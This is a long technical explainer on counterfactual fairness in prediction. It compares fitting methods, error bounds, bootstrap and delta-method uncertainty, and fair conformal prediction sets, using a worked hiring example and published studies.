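They then checked whether the first two predictors were unfair. Assuming that the level 2 model was true, they simulated the students' records under a different race or sex and compared the predictions. The predictor with all features changed its output when race changed but hardly at all when sex did. Sex made little difference because the fitted weights were almost equal for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 for college grades, and 1.1 for both in the entrance test). The finding about sex depends on those weights, which selection into law school could have distorted.

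### Likelihood with a limit on the unfair effect

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, add a fairness constraint to maximum likelihood estimation. They choose the coefficients that make the observed data most probable while keeping the estimated unfair effect in a narrow range around zero. In the hiring example, t + a(b + gh) would have to be roughly zero. The fitted equations describe a "fair world" that is as close to the real one as the constraint allows.

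The difficulty comes with new applicants. Suppose the fit meets the condition by setting t and *a* to zero and leaves the other coefficients at their true values. Putting an applicant's 48 and 44 into the new performance equation gives 47.2. This prediction leaves out the supervisors' markdown, but the 48 is a real-world score that still includes the four-point loss. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) explains that there is no obvious principled way to know what the applicant would have scored in the fair world. The original method therefore averages over all the scores that someone in the applicant's group could have had there.

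In this fair world, members average 50 on the test and 20 − 1 + 25 = 44 on experience. Every member gets a prediction of 10 + 25 + 13.2 = 48.2, and every non-member gets 48.5, so an applicant's own results no longer affect the prediction. Background variables that A does not affect, such as age, could still distinguish applicants, but the employer's file has none.

Chiappa and Gillam point out that the analyst has to average over L even if the fit does not change the equation for L, because the recorded L contains part of the loss in M. They also discuss an alternative from Kilbertus and colleagues, which sets t to zero and b to −gh. With the true g and h, the weight on the test score would be −0.15, which cancels the 0.15 points that a test point adds through experience. The analyst then does not need to average, but the test score no longer has a net influence.

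The loss of accuracy from averaging is clearest in the Adult data, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser treated the direct effect of sex and every route through marital status as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam report that accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. For the 2019 conference version, Chiappa reran the method with stricter and looser limits on the unfair effect. This effect is measured as an odds ratio, where 1 means no unfair effect, and it was 3.64 without any limit.

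| Upper limit on the unfair effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3.7 | 73.8% |
| 3.6 | 73.8% |
| 1.05 | 73.4% |

Accuracy had already fallen to 73.8% at a limit of 3.7, which does not constrain anything. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from averaging, and removing the unfair effect lowers accuracy by only another 0.4 points. Chiappa and Gillam report that a dummy classifier, which ignores a person's record, gets about 74% on these data, so the averaged predictor had lost nearly everything it could learn from individual records.

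Nabi and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to rewrite the outcome equation so that the unfair effect becomes a single coefficient. The performance equation from the hiring example would become

Y = 48.5 − 4.6A + (0.5M + 0.3L) − (38.5 − 2.6A) + e_Y

The last bracket is the average of 0.5M + 0.3L when A acts only along the unfair routes, which is 38.5 for non-members and 35.9 for members. The analyst can now remove the unfair effect by deleting the term −4.6A and fitting the rest with standard software. If the other coefficients kept their values, the applicant's own record would give 48.5 + 37.2 − 35.9 = 49.8, the same result as the linear correction. In a real fit, those coefficients would change, because without that term they would account for part of the gap between the groups.

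The other remedy is to fit the model to past employees and current applicants together, treating the applicants' future performance as missing data. The analyst then predicts from each applicant's actual record, without averaging. In simulations with 7,000 records, a fifth of which lacked outcomes, the average squared error was 1.00 with no limit, 3.55 with the original method, and 1.17 and 1.54 with two versions of the new method.

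These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Only the direct effect was unfair in the simulation, so the method could safely use the mediator as recorded. The two best versions also reweight the people in the data to help bring the average unfair effect close to zero, and Nabi and colleagues report effects averaged over this reweighted population. The effect among the actual applicants could be larger. Because the method fits everyone together, an applicant's score can also depend on who else applies, and a single late application requires a new fit.

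### The smallest change that removes the average effect

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, start from the most accurate prediction and look for the smallest change, in average squared terms, that brings the unfair effect to zero. They derive a formula for it:

fair prediction = ψ(z) − Θ × D(z) / E[D(Z)²]

Here ψ(z) is the unconstrained prediction for someone with record z, and Θ is the average unfair effect (−4.6 in the hiring example). D(z) measures how strongly that average responds when the predictions for people with record z change. For the employer's three unfair routes, it is

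- −1 / P(A = 0) for non-members
- p(L | A = 0, M) / p(L | A = 1, M), divided by P(A = 1), for members

The ratio compares how common a member's experience rating is among non-members and among members with the same test score. Suppose that 40% of applicants are members and that e_L is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The formula then gives these changes:

| Applicant | Change in prediction |
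|---|---|
| Member with e_L = −4 | +0.8 |
| Member with e_L = 1 (the applicant) | +2.7 |
| Member with e_L = 4 | +5.7 |
| Any non-member | −1.6 |

Under the hiring equations, every member lost 4.6 points to the unfair routes, but the members in the table get back between 2.3 and 7.2 points relative to non-members. The average unfair effect is exactly zero, but the individual adjustments are whatever minimizes squared error.

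In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, membership raises the outcome by 0.75, and one background variable affects both membership and the outcome. A simple fix is to predict for everyone as if they belonged to group 0. Nabi and Benkeser call this suboptimal because the average squared change is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the formula. But the simple fix gives each person the same prediction they would get if they were in the other group, as counterfactual fairness requires, and the formula does not. The formula makes the largest changes for people whose background is rare in their group. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that such a correction affects some people more than others, and suggest considering constraints that hold separately for each background profile.

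### Variational inference with an independence penalty

Chiappa and Gillam's linear correction keeps the individual's residuals and assumes they don't depend on A. To show how this assumption can fail, Chiappa and Gillam generated data in which the equation for M contains an extra non-linear term that depends on A and a background variable, then fitted a linear equation without that term. The term ended up in the residuals, so their distribution differed between the groups.

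Something similar would happen in the hiring example if membership lowered scores by 8 points in one region and had no effect in another, with half the members in each, and the analyst's equation had a single effect of A. The fitted effect would be −4, so members' residuals would be 4 points too low in the first region and 4 points too high in the second. Least squares would still make them average zero, but they would form two humps, while non-members' residuals would form one. If the applicant with a score of 48 comes from the first region, the true noise is 6, but the residual is 2. The corrected score is then 52 when it should be 56.

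Chiappa and Gillam's solution is to split the noise of each mediator that needs correcting into a part H, which they use for prediction, and a remainder. During training they penalise any difference between the distributions of H in the two groups. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares people in pairs:

average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

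The similarity of two values of H is close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. When both groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. A weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

The equations can now be neural networks, and the exact distribution of H given a person's record is usually too hard to compute. Variational inference approximates this distribution with a normal distribution whose mean and variance another neural network computes from the record. Training adjusts all the networks together to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, minus the penalty. For the applicant, the analyst follows the steps of the linear correction, but replaces the residuals with values of H drawn from the approximate distribution and averages the predictions over many draws.

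Kusner and colleagues had already objected to such penalties in an earlier method by Louizos and colleagues. They argued that a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and that the inferred traits need no further processing if a real causal mechanism justifies the model. Chiappa and Gillam reply, in effect, that the model is often wrong. When they fitted a hidden variable without the penalty, it absorbed the extra term just as the residuals had, even though the model assumed the variable was independent of A.

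Both points seem right. A difference between the groups' distributions of H is a useful warning that an equation is wrong, but making the distributions match does not correct the equation. In the example with two regions, the penalty could merge the members' two humps into one and still leave people from the first region ranked too low. The groups' distributions would then match, but the members who lost 8 points might not get them back.

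Chiappa and Gillam tested the method on three data sets. In the altered Berkeley data described earlier, department choice needed no correction, but they passed it through a hidden variable anyway to see how much information this would lose. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%, which could easily be chance, because the standard error with 1,026 test records is about 1.5 points.

The strength of the penalty mattered a lot on the Adult data. In the 2019 version, Chiappa's model predicted income with 82.7% accuracy without adjustment.

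| Penalty weight β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% |
| 5,000 | about 78% |
| 10,000 | 73.4% |

Chiappa considered 78% the fair accuracy because the histograms of H looked similar for women and men at that point. That is better than the 73.4% from the constrained likelihood, but the advantage depends on the choice of β, and a stronger penalty would have removed it. As β grew, the distributions of H also lost their separate peaks, which means the method was discarding information about individuals. The earlier version of the experiment was just as sensitive to the length of training, with accuracy falling from 80.2% after 8,000 steps to 74.0% after 20,000. The true counterfactuals for these people are unknown, so nobody can tell from the data which setting was right.

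The German Credit data describe 1,000 loan applicants, whom the lender classifies as good or bad risks. Chiappa treated the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with its effect through savings, housing and the state of the applicant's current account. Accuracy was 76.0% at every value of β, the same as without adjustment. The distributions of H were already similar for women and men, so there was little difference for the penalty to reduce. The test set had only 300 people, too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.

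### Generating the missing mediators

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, object to using any hidden variables. Different hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so the ones a variational method finds are not guaranteed to give the right counterfactuals. Their method generates the counterfactual mediators directly.

One method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator takes a person's background, group and mediators, and produces the mediators the person would have had in each group. The discriminator receives the person's real record and the generated counterfactual, and is trained to identify the real one. The generator is trained to make the two harder to distinguish, until the generated scores of group members have the same distribution as the real scores of non-members with the same background.

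A third network, the predictor, then learns to predict the outcome from the background and the mediators. Its training includes a penalty on the squared difference between its predictions for each real record and its generated counterfactual. The method uses counterfactuals only in training, so when someone applies, the predictor uses their actual record without correction.

In the hiring example, a predictor can be fairer if it uses A, which Ma and colleagues also exclude on the grounds that it could only make predictions less fair. The applicant's record is (48, 44), and if the whole effect of A is unfair, the counterfactual record is (52, 47). A linear predictor without A gives these two records the same score only if 4 times its weight on M plus 3 times its weight on L equals zero. If it gives experience a positive weight, it must therefore give test scores a negative one. A predictor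 that uses A can cancel A's influence, as M + 4A does in the earlier example, and still give sensible weights to both M and L. Without A, the employer has to choose between a somewhat unfair predictor and one that ignores most of the information from the test.

The method's main advantage is a proof that the generator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right answer as the data grow. The proof requires:

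- a single continuous mediator
- no hidden common cause of A and the mediator, once the analyst accounts for background
- people from both groups at every background
- a mediator that always rises, or always falls, with the person's noise

Even then, training the generator may produce either of two answers, one that keeps people's ranks and one that reverses them. Ma and colleagues therefore train ten generators and penalise the predictor using the one that makes it look least fair. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the ten training runs will produce both answers. The proof also doesn't cover the hiring example, because that example has two mediators.

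Ma and colleagues simulated 101,570 records based on the law school survey so that they could test methods against known counterfactuals. Sex was the protected attribute, and passing the bar exam was the outcome. They scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its measured unfairness. Their method scored highest, by up to about 30%, including when the equations contained a sine function. On the Adult data, the penalty made the predictions for men and women much more alike. But that dataset has no known counterfactuals, so they had to measure unfairness with counterfactuals they had generated themselves.

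They also compared their predictions for criminal defendants with the COMPAS risk score. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share classified as high risk fell from 42% with COMPAS to 35% with their method. The share of reoffenders it missed rose from 27% to 30%, and overall accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.5%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fairness penalty, because a network trained without it might also have wrongly classified fewer people as high risk than COMPAS did.

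### Doubly robust estimation

Every method so far depends on a model of the outcome or the mediators, and a mistake in that model can bias the result. Doubly robust estimation gives the analyst a second chance. Suppose the goal is the average outcome if everyone had A = 0. Let m(x) be the predicted outcome under A = 0 for a person with background x. The estimate is the average, over everyone in the data, of

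- m(x) for people with A = 1
- m(x) + (Y − m(x)) / P(A = 0 | x) for people with A = 0

The second line corrects the average using m's prediction errors for people in group 0. If m is right, those errors average to zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the weighted errors estimate how far off m is on average, and adding them corrects for it. The estimate is therefore consistent if either model is right.

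The correction works only for the average. The formula for an individual member contains only m(x), so any error in that person's prediction remains. Suppose m is 1 point too high for half of the people and right for the other half. The average error would be 0.5, and subtracting it from everybody would leave half of the predictions 0.5 too high and make the other half 0.5 too low. Even a perfect m(x) is an average over people with the same background. How a particular member would have differed from that average depends on the assumption about ranks, which no estimator can supply.

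Doubly robust estimates suit questions about groups. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) uses them to study how long patients survive after admission to intensive care. The data cover 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, in 181 Australian hospitals. Many patients were still alive when the records ended, so Plečko derives a correction that also accounts for these incomplete survival times. He fits the models to one part of the data, evaluates the correction on the rest, and then swaps the parts, so the correction for each patient uses models fitted without that patient's record.

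For the first three weeks, non-Indigenous patients had a growing advantage in survival. The gap then shrank, and after 80 days it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Plečko splits it into three parts:

- Through illness: Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic disease, which reduced their survival by almost 3 percentage points at 50 days and by more later.
- Through background: they were younger on average, which improved their survival.
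- Directly: among patients with comparable background and illness, Indigenous patients survived somewhat more often.

These parts nearly cancel, so comparing survival rates alone would have missed a large disadvantage in a population where fewer than 10% died. The split is valid only if there are no hidden common causes, and Plečko names remoteness and genetic variation as possible ones. A hospital could use the results to decide where to look for the causes of worse outcomes, but not to estimate how long one Indigenous patient would have lived as a non-Indigenous person.

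An accurate estimate of the average effect can be the wrong input for a fair predictor. Nabi and Benkeser tried four estimators of the unfair effect in their formula, on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of five sample sizes. When all the models were correct, every estimator removed the effect in large samples. When they left an interaction out of the outcome regression, an estimator that relied on that regression still removed the effect from the predictions. One that weighted the recorded outcomes instead of using the regression did not, and the robust combination also seemed to leave some of the effect.

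A flawed regression can contain a different unfair effect from the one in the population, and the employer has to remove the effect that is in the predictions. For example, if a poor regression put the unfair effect at −3 points when the true effect was −4.6, subtracting the true value would overcorrect the predictions by 1.6 points.

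## How sampling error reaches the individual score

Even with the right equations and a sound fitting method, a different file of past employees would have given slightly different coefficients. This variation is sampling error. It shrinks as the file grows, unlike errors from hidden causes or wrong equations. A standard error measures its typical size. In about 95% of files, the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives the usual 95% interval.

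Regression software prints a standard error for each coefficient, but an applicant's score depends on several coefficients, some of them multiplied together. The employer therefore has to work out how the coefficients' errors combine.

### The standard error of the adjustment

The delta method is the usual way to estimate the standard error of an individual score. It multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by the amount the score changes when that coefficient changes by one unit. If the errors in the coefficients are unrelated, the squares of these products add up to the squared standard error of the score.

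The adjustment in the hiring example is −(t + a(b + gh)). Suppose the fits gave the standard errors below.

| Coefficient | Estimate | Standard error | Change in adjustment per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (markdown) | −2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| a (A → M) | −4 | 1.0 | b + gh = 0.65 | 0.65 |
| b (M → Y) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| g (L → Y) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| h (M → L) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.07 |

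The squared contributions add up to 1.12, so the standard error is 1.06. The adjustment is 4.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 6.7. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from *t* and *a*, the two coefficients that measure differences between the groups.

Michael Sobel applied the delta method to products of coefficients in *Asymptotic Confidence Intervals for Indirect Effects in Structural Equation Models* (1982). For the route A → M → Y alone, the formula is

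SE(ab)² = a² SE(b)² + b² SE(a)²

This gives 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so the standard error of this route's two-point effect is 0.54.

*Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data* notes that the formula assumes independent estimates of the two coefficients. This is reasonable for *a* and *b*, which come from separate equations with independent noise, but not for *t*, *b* and *g*, which come from the same regression. Members have lower test scores, so a regression that overestimates *b* tends to overestimate *t* as well, and the two errors partly cancel in the sum. Including the covariances implied by least squares would reduce the standard error of the adjustment from 1.06 to 1.02.

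Saunders and Blume (2017), in *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis*, use this covariance to obtain an indirect effect and its variance from a single regression. Their simplest variance treats the mediator values as fixed, which leaves out the error in *a*. They also derive the missing term, but argue that it becomes negligible in moderately large samples because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the term they keep shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio of the two stays the same. For A → M → Y, the term they keep is 0.04 and the missing term is 0.25. An employer who used the simpler variance would report a standard error of 0.2 instead of 0.54.

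Sobel's interval also assumes that the estimated product has a normal distribution. *Robust and Efficient Mediation Analysis via Huber Loss* warns that this assumption may fail when both coefficients are small. Saunders and Blume add that the distribution tends to be skewed, so the interval is often too far to one side. If *a* and *b* were each two standard errors from zero, the estimated product would have the wrong sign in 4.4% of samples, but the normal approximation gives 7.9%. In the hiring example, *b* is ten standard errors from zero, so the approximation works well.

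### The standard error of the adjusted score

The employer ranks applicants by the adjusted score, which has a different standard error because t cancels. For the applicant with a test score of 48 and an experience rating of 44, the adjusted score is the prediction for a non-member with a corrected test score of 52 and a corrected experience rating of 46.

Suppose the errors in b0, b and g together give the fitted performance equation a standard error of 0.4 at that point. Errors in *a* and h shift the corrected values and contribute 0.65 and 0.07, as before. The adjusted score of 49.8 therefore has a standard error of √(0.16 + 0.42 + 0.01) = 0.77 and an interval from 48.3 to 51.3.

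The adjusted score is therefore more precise than the adjustment that produces it.

With a pass mark of 49, the applicant passes, but the interval includes failing scores. If the true adjusted score is 49.8, the applicant would fail with about 15% of files of this size.

Comparisons between applicants have standard errors of their own:

- The applicant is 2.6 points ahead of a non-member with the same record, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.0. The order of these two is fairly secure, although it is unclear whether the applicant should pass.
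- The applicant is 1.0 point ahead of another member with the same experience and a test score of 46, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Both scores contain the same error in *a*, so it cancels.

These intervals describe uncertainty about the equations, not about how well the applicant will perform. If ratings vary around the performance equation with a standard deviation of 5, a 95% interval for the rating of a non-member with the corrected record runs from about 40 to 60.

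### The smaller group limits the precision

The estimate of *a* is the difference between two group averages. If test scores have a standard deviation s within each group, and the file contains n₁ members and n₀ non-members, then

SE(a) = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

The smaller group contributes the larger share of the sampling variance. With a standard deviation of 10, a file of 110 members and 1,100 non-members gives the standard error of 1.0 used above.

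| Members | Non-members | Standard error of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 2,200 | 0.98 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.74 |
| 605 | 605 | 0.57 |

Adding 110 members helps far more than adding 1,100 non-members. Even an unlimited number of non-members would leave the standard error at 0.95. To halve the current standard error, the employer would need about 630 members, almost six times as many as it has.

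This problem is particularly serious for fairness adjustments, because the group that needs the correction often has few records. If an employer has discriminated in hiring, its records of past employees are least informative about the people it turned away. Dividing the group, for example by both race and sex, makes the problem worse. If the employer split the 110 members into two equal subgroups and estimated a separate effect for each, each standard error would rise to 1.38.

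### Errors that a whole group shares

Many errors in prediction average close to zero over a large group, such as 1,000 applicants. One applicant sleeps badly before the test and scores too low, while another guesses well and scores too high.

Every member's score uses the same estimate of *a*, so an error in that estimate does not average out across members. An estimate of −5 instead of −4 gives every member the same extra 0.65 points, whether 10 members apply or 10,000. Only more data on past employees would reduce the error.

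A shared error can change many decisions even when it is small for each person. Suppose 1,000 members apply, and their correct adjusted scores average 48.2 with a standard deviation of 6.5. About 450 of them should pass a mark of 49. Estimates of −5 and −3 are each one standard error from the truth, but about 490 members pass with the first and about 410 with the second.

The intervals for 1,000 members largely reflect the same uncertainty about *a*. If the true value of *a* is −3, all the members' scores are too high together. An employer who reports only the interval for each applicant would hide this shared error, because the uncertainties may look separate.

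### When estimates become inputs

The calculation above included the errors in *a* and h because both appear in the score formula. An analyst who works in two stages can easily omit these errors. The first stage computes the corrected record, and the second enters it into the performance regression. The software then treats the 52 and 46 as measured values and reports only the regression's own standard error of 0.4. The resulting interval, 49.02 to 50.6, lies just above the pass mark, whereas the correct interval is 48.3 to 51.3.

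Economists call inputs estimated in an earlier stage generated regressors. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, analysed the problem they cause. Second-stage estimates can still approach the truth as the sample grows, but their usual standard errors are generally wrong. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, observed that researchers often still treated generated regressors as ordinary data, and proposed a form of least squares that allows for the extra error.

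In Kusner and colleagues' predictor, sampling error reaches the individual score through the inputs, which are residuals. A member's residual for M is their test score minus the members' average. The average has a standard error of 0.95 for the 110 members and 0.30 for the 1,100 non-members. The second regression does not account for either error, so it overstates the precision of members' scores more than that of non-members' scores.

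A bootstrap of the whole procedure avoids the need for a special formula:

1. Draw people at random from the employer's file, with replacement, until the new file is as large as the original. Keep each person's A, M, L and Y together.
2. Refit every equation on the new file.
3. Recompute the applicant's residuals, corrected record and adjusted score from the new equations.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

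The second step matters most because if the analyst computes the residuals once and resamples only for the final regression, the bootstrap repeats the original mistake. The same applies to anything else the analyst chose using the data, such as the strength of a penalty.

Saunders and Blume also prefer the bootstrap to Sobel's formula when distributions are skewed. The bootstrap's main drawback is computing time, which is trivial for three linear regressions but considerable for neural networks.

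*fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) describes software for the rank-based correction of records. The software includes a bootstrap, which lets users examine the error from a finite sample, the randomness in breaking ties between people with equal values, or both. Tie-breaking matters for pass-or-fail variables, where ties are common. The documentation also separates the analysis for a decision-maker from the analysis for an individual. The distinction is useful because an employer may find that the overall pass rate hardly changes between bootstrap samples, even though a particular applicant's result changes from one sample to the next.

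### From errors in counterfactuals to unfair predictions

Standard errors describe how far a score may be from its correct value. Sampling error can also make the score unfair, meaning that it would differ if the person belonged to the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on this difference. The paper assumes that the noise is independent of A and that a person's record and group together determine the noise exactly. Each record then has a single counterfactual.

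They first ask which counterfactually fair predictor is most accurate. Fairness requires one prediction for both of a person's records, the actual one and the counterfactual one. The single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the best predictions for the two records, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

fair prediction = P(A = a) × φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) × φ(x′, a′)

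Here φ is the most accurate unconstrained predictor, x is the actual record and x′ is the counterfactual record. The same formula is optimal for yes-or-no outcomes under the standard loss for predicted probabilities.

Suppose that the whole effect of A is unfair and that 40% of applicants are members. The applicant's unadjusted prediction is 45.2, and the prediction for the counterfactual record (52, 47) is 50.1. The fair prediction is 0.4 × 45.2 + 0.6 × 50.1 = 48.14, the same as the residual-only prediction in the section on fitting methods. The two match because, under the paper's assumptions, the weighted average equals the expected outcome given the noise terms, and a well-fitted predictor built on residuals estimates that same quantity.

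Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much counterfactual fairness increases prediction error. The expected squared error rises by the variance of A times the average squared difference between a person's two expected outcomes. In the hiring example this is 0.24 × 4.9² = 5.8. If the noise in the ratings has a variance of 25, the typical error rises from 5.0 to about 5.5. No counterfactually fair predictor can have a smaller error, but the error is measured against ratings that already contain the supervisors' markdown.

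In practice the analyst has to estimate the counterfactual record. Let ε be the largest distance between an estimated counterfactual and the true one, over all people. Let K be the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change when a record moves by one unit. Zhou and colleagues prove that

average unfairness ≤ K × ε

where unfairness is the absolute difference between the predictions a person would get in the two worlds. The bound applies even if φ is inaccurate. With perfect counterfactuals, the average is fair for any φ, so a bad predictor makes the result less accurate but not less fair.

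The bound is almost exact for the hiring equations. The weights on M and L are 0.5 and 0.3, so K = √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.583. If the estimate of *a* is off by 1, the counterfactual test score is off by 1 and the experience rating by 0.5, so ε = √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The bound, Kε, is therefore 0.652, and the actual unfairness is 0.65.

With flexible models the bound can be much looser, because both K and ε are worst cases. One person with a badly estimated counterfactual can determine ε for everyone. Analysts cannot calculate ε from real data, because nobody observes the true counterfactuals. The result is therefore more useful for designing a predictor than for certifying one. It is a reason to choose smooth predictors, which do not turn a small error in a record into a large change in a score.

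For the same error in *a*, a second bound limits the increase in expected squared error to 1.64. If the employer estimates −5, the increase is 1.63. But if the employer estimates −3, the expected squared error falls by 1.43, because correcting too little moves the predictions back towards the accurate but unfair ones. Both mistakes create 0.65 points of unfairness. An employer who chose between estimates of *a* by predictive accuracy would therefore tend to undercorrect.

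### Experiments with added noise

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with known counterfactuals, using linear and cubic equations for numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. They compared it with a predictor that uses only the noise terms, and with a method by Zuo and colleagues that averages the records instead of the predictions. With exact counterfactuals, all three were perfectly fair, and Zhou's method had the lowest prediction error. The noise-term predictor has the same theoretical optimum as Zhou's method, so its higher error must come from how well the fitting algorithm learned from a limited sample.

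They then added random noise to the counterfactuals and to the noise terms. When the added noise averaged zero, all the methods generally became less fair and less accurate as the noise grew, but the new method remained the best at every noise level. When they instead added a constant shift, the two older methods were fairer, although the new one was still more accurate. The new method was the fairest again once the random part of the error was large enough.

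An error in *a* does not closely resemble either kind of noise. It is the same for every member, whereas the random noise differs from person to person. The constant shift cancels when a predictor uses only the noise terms, because it affects them equally in both worlds, but an error in *a* does not cancel, because it affects the estimated noise of members and not of non-members. In the hiring example, each unit of error would make the residual-only predictor unfair by 0.65 points, the same amount as the weighted average.

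In the experiments, the method tolerated errors in the counterfactuals better when Zhou and colleagues replaced the trained predictor φ with the exact formula. They attribute the difference to training, since φ had learned only from real records and might predict poorly for estimated counterfactuals unlike any of them. To address this, they add each person's estimated counterfactual to the training data, with the same outcome as the real record.

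In data simulated from the law school survey, with sex as the protected attribute, the improved version was both fairer and more accurate than the two older methods. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in data simulated from the Adult census records. The results are averages over five runs, reported without error bars, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Errors that build up over repeated decisions

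Some systems make a series of decisions about the same person, and each decision affects the next record. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with PowerED, a trial that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm assigned patients a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a live call with a counsellor. It used reinforcement learning, which learns a decision rule from the rewards that followed earlier decisions. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relies on reported pain could give them too few live calls.

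To correct a patient's record in week 5, the analyst needs the counterfactual record for week 4, which depends on the one for week 3, and so on. Suppose 80% of an error in one week's pain score carries over to the next, and the estimated group effect adds a new error of 0.2 points each week. After 12 weeks the counterfactual pain score is off by 0.93 points, almost five times the first week's error.

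Wang and colleagues assume additive noise and prove a bound on unfairness. With high probability, the difference between the decisions a patient would get in the two worlds is at most

2(2ξ)^α + (2Kε)^α

Here ξ is the error in the learned values of the actions, ε is the largest error in the counterfactual records and rewards, and K again measures how strongly errors in the records affect the inputs to the decision rule. The exponent α depends on how often the best actions are nearly tied. When near-ties are common, α is small and more data helps less. Halving both errors halves the bound if α = 1, but lowers it by only 29% if α = 0.5.

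The reward lost through estimation has an upper bound. The bound's term for counterfactual errors contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the weight of next week's reward relative to this week's. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 1,000. The bound shows what the loss depends on, but it is probably too loose to predict how large the loss would be in a real trial.

In simulations with 10 decisions per person, unfairness was measured as the share of decisions that would change if the person belonged to another group. This share fell as the number of people rose from 100 to 2,000.

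*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* replaces the assumption of additive noise with the weaker assumption that people keep their ranks. Its bound on unfairness again depends on the errors in the learned values and the counterfactuals, and adds the probability that the counterfactual errors are too large for the rest of the bound to apply. More data helps only if the counterfactual errors shrink as the sample grows. In simulations with non-additive noise, the rank-based method became fairer with more people, while the additive method remained less fair and gave unstable results.

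The paper also applied the methods to 207 patients from the opioid trial. The table gives the estimated share of decisions that would change with each attribute.

| Decision rule | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive correction | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank-based correction | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

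For sex, both corrections did slightly worse than leaving the attribute out. The paper suggests this is because sex had little relation to the recorded pain scores, so there was little unfairness to remove, and estimation error added more than the correction took away. The difference is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance. The figures also rely on counterfactuals from the rank-based method, which could favour that method.

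The hiring example shows why the explanation is plausible in general. Suppose membership lowered test scores by only 0.5 points, and the standard error of *a* was still 1.0. Each member would lose 0.33 points of predicted performance if the employer left the test score uncorrected, but correcting it would produce an average error of 0.52 points, in either direction. An estimated correction reduces the error on average only if the true effect is larger than about 0.8 standard errors. For a small group with a modest disadvantage, the employer may not have enough data to meet that condition.

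### Fair prediction sets

An employer could report a range of likely ratings for each applicant instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction is a standard way to construct such ranges:

1. Set aside some past employees whose files played no part in fitting the predictor.
2. Calculate how far the prediction missed each one's actual rating.
3. Find the distance q that about 90% of the misses do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of people.
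4. Give each new applicant the range from q below the prediction to q above it.

If the applicants resemble the people set aside, at least 90% of the ranges will contain the actual rating. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, though the ranges will be wider. But the range is not counterfactually fair, because it moves up or down with the prediction when A changes.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) changes how the method measures a miss. For each possible rating, it calculates the miss from the prediction in each world and combines the two, for example by averaging them. The applicant's predictions are 45.2 and 50.1, so a rating of 44 misses by 1.2 and 6.1, which average 3.65. The applicant would have the same two predictions if they belonged to the other group, so the range is the same in both worlds.

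They tested this on the law school data, with race as the protected attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. In the table, disparity is the fraction of the two worlds' combined range that they do not share, so 0 means the ranges are identical.

| Method | Average width | Coverage | Disparity | Disparity with noisy counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranges | 2.85 | 89.8% | 0.405 | 0.405 |
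| Both worlds' ranges joined together | 3.57 | 94.4% | 0 | 0.036 |
| Ranges around Zhou and colleagues' predictor | 2.96 | 89.7% | 0 | 0.037 |
| Average of the two misses | 3.11 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.029 |

Guldogan and colleagues' method made the ranges 9% wider than ordinary ones. Ranges around Zhou and colleagues' fair predictor were only 4% wider, but Guldogan and colleagues point out that their method works with an existing predictor without retraining it. That is convenient, but the original prediction remains unfair, so an employer who shows the fair range and still ranks people by that prediction has not made the ranking fairer.

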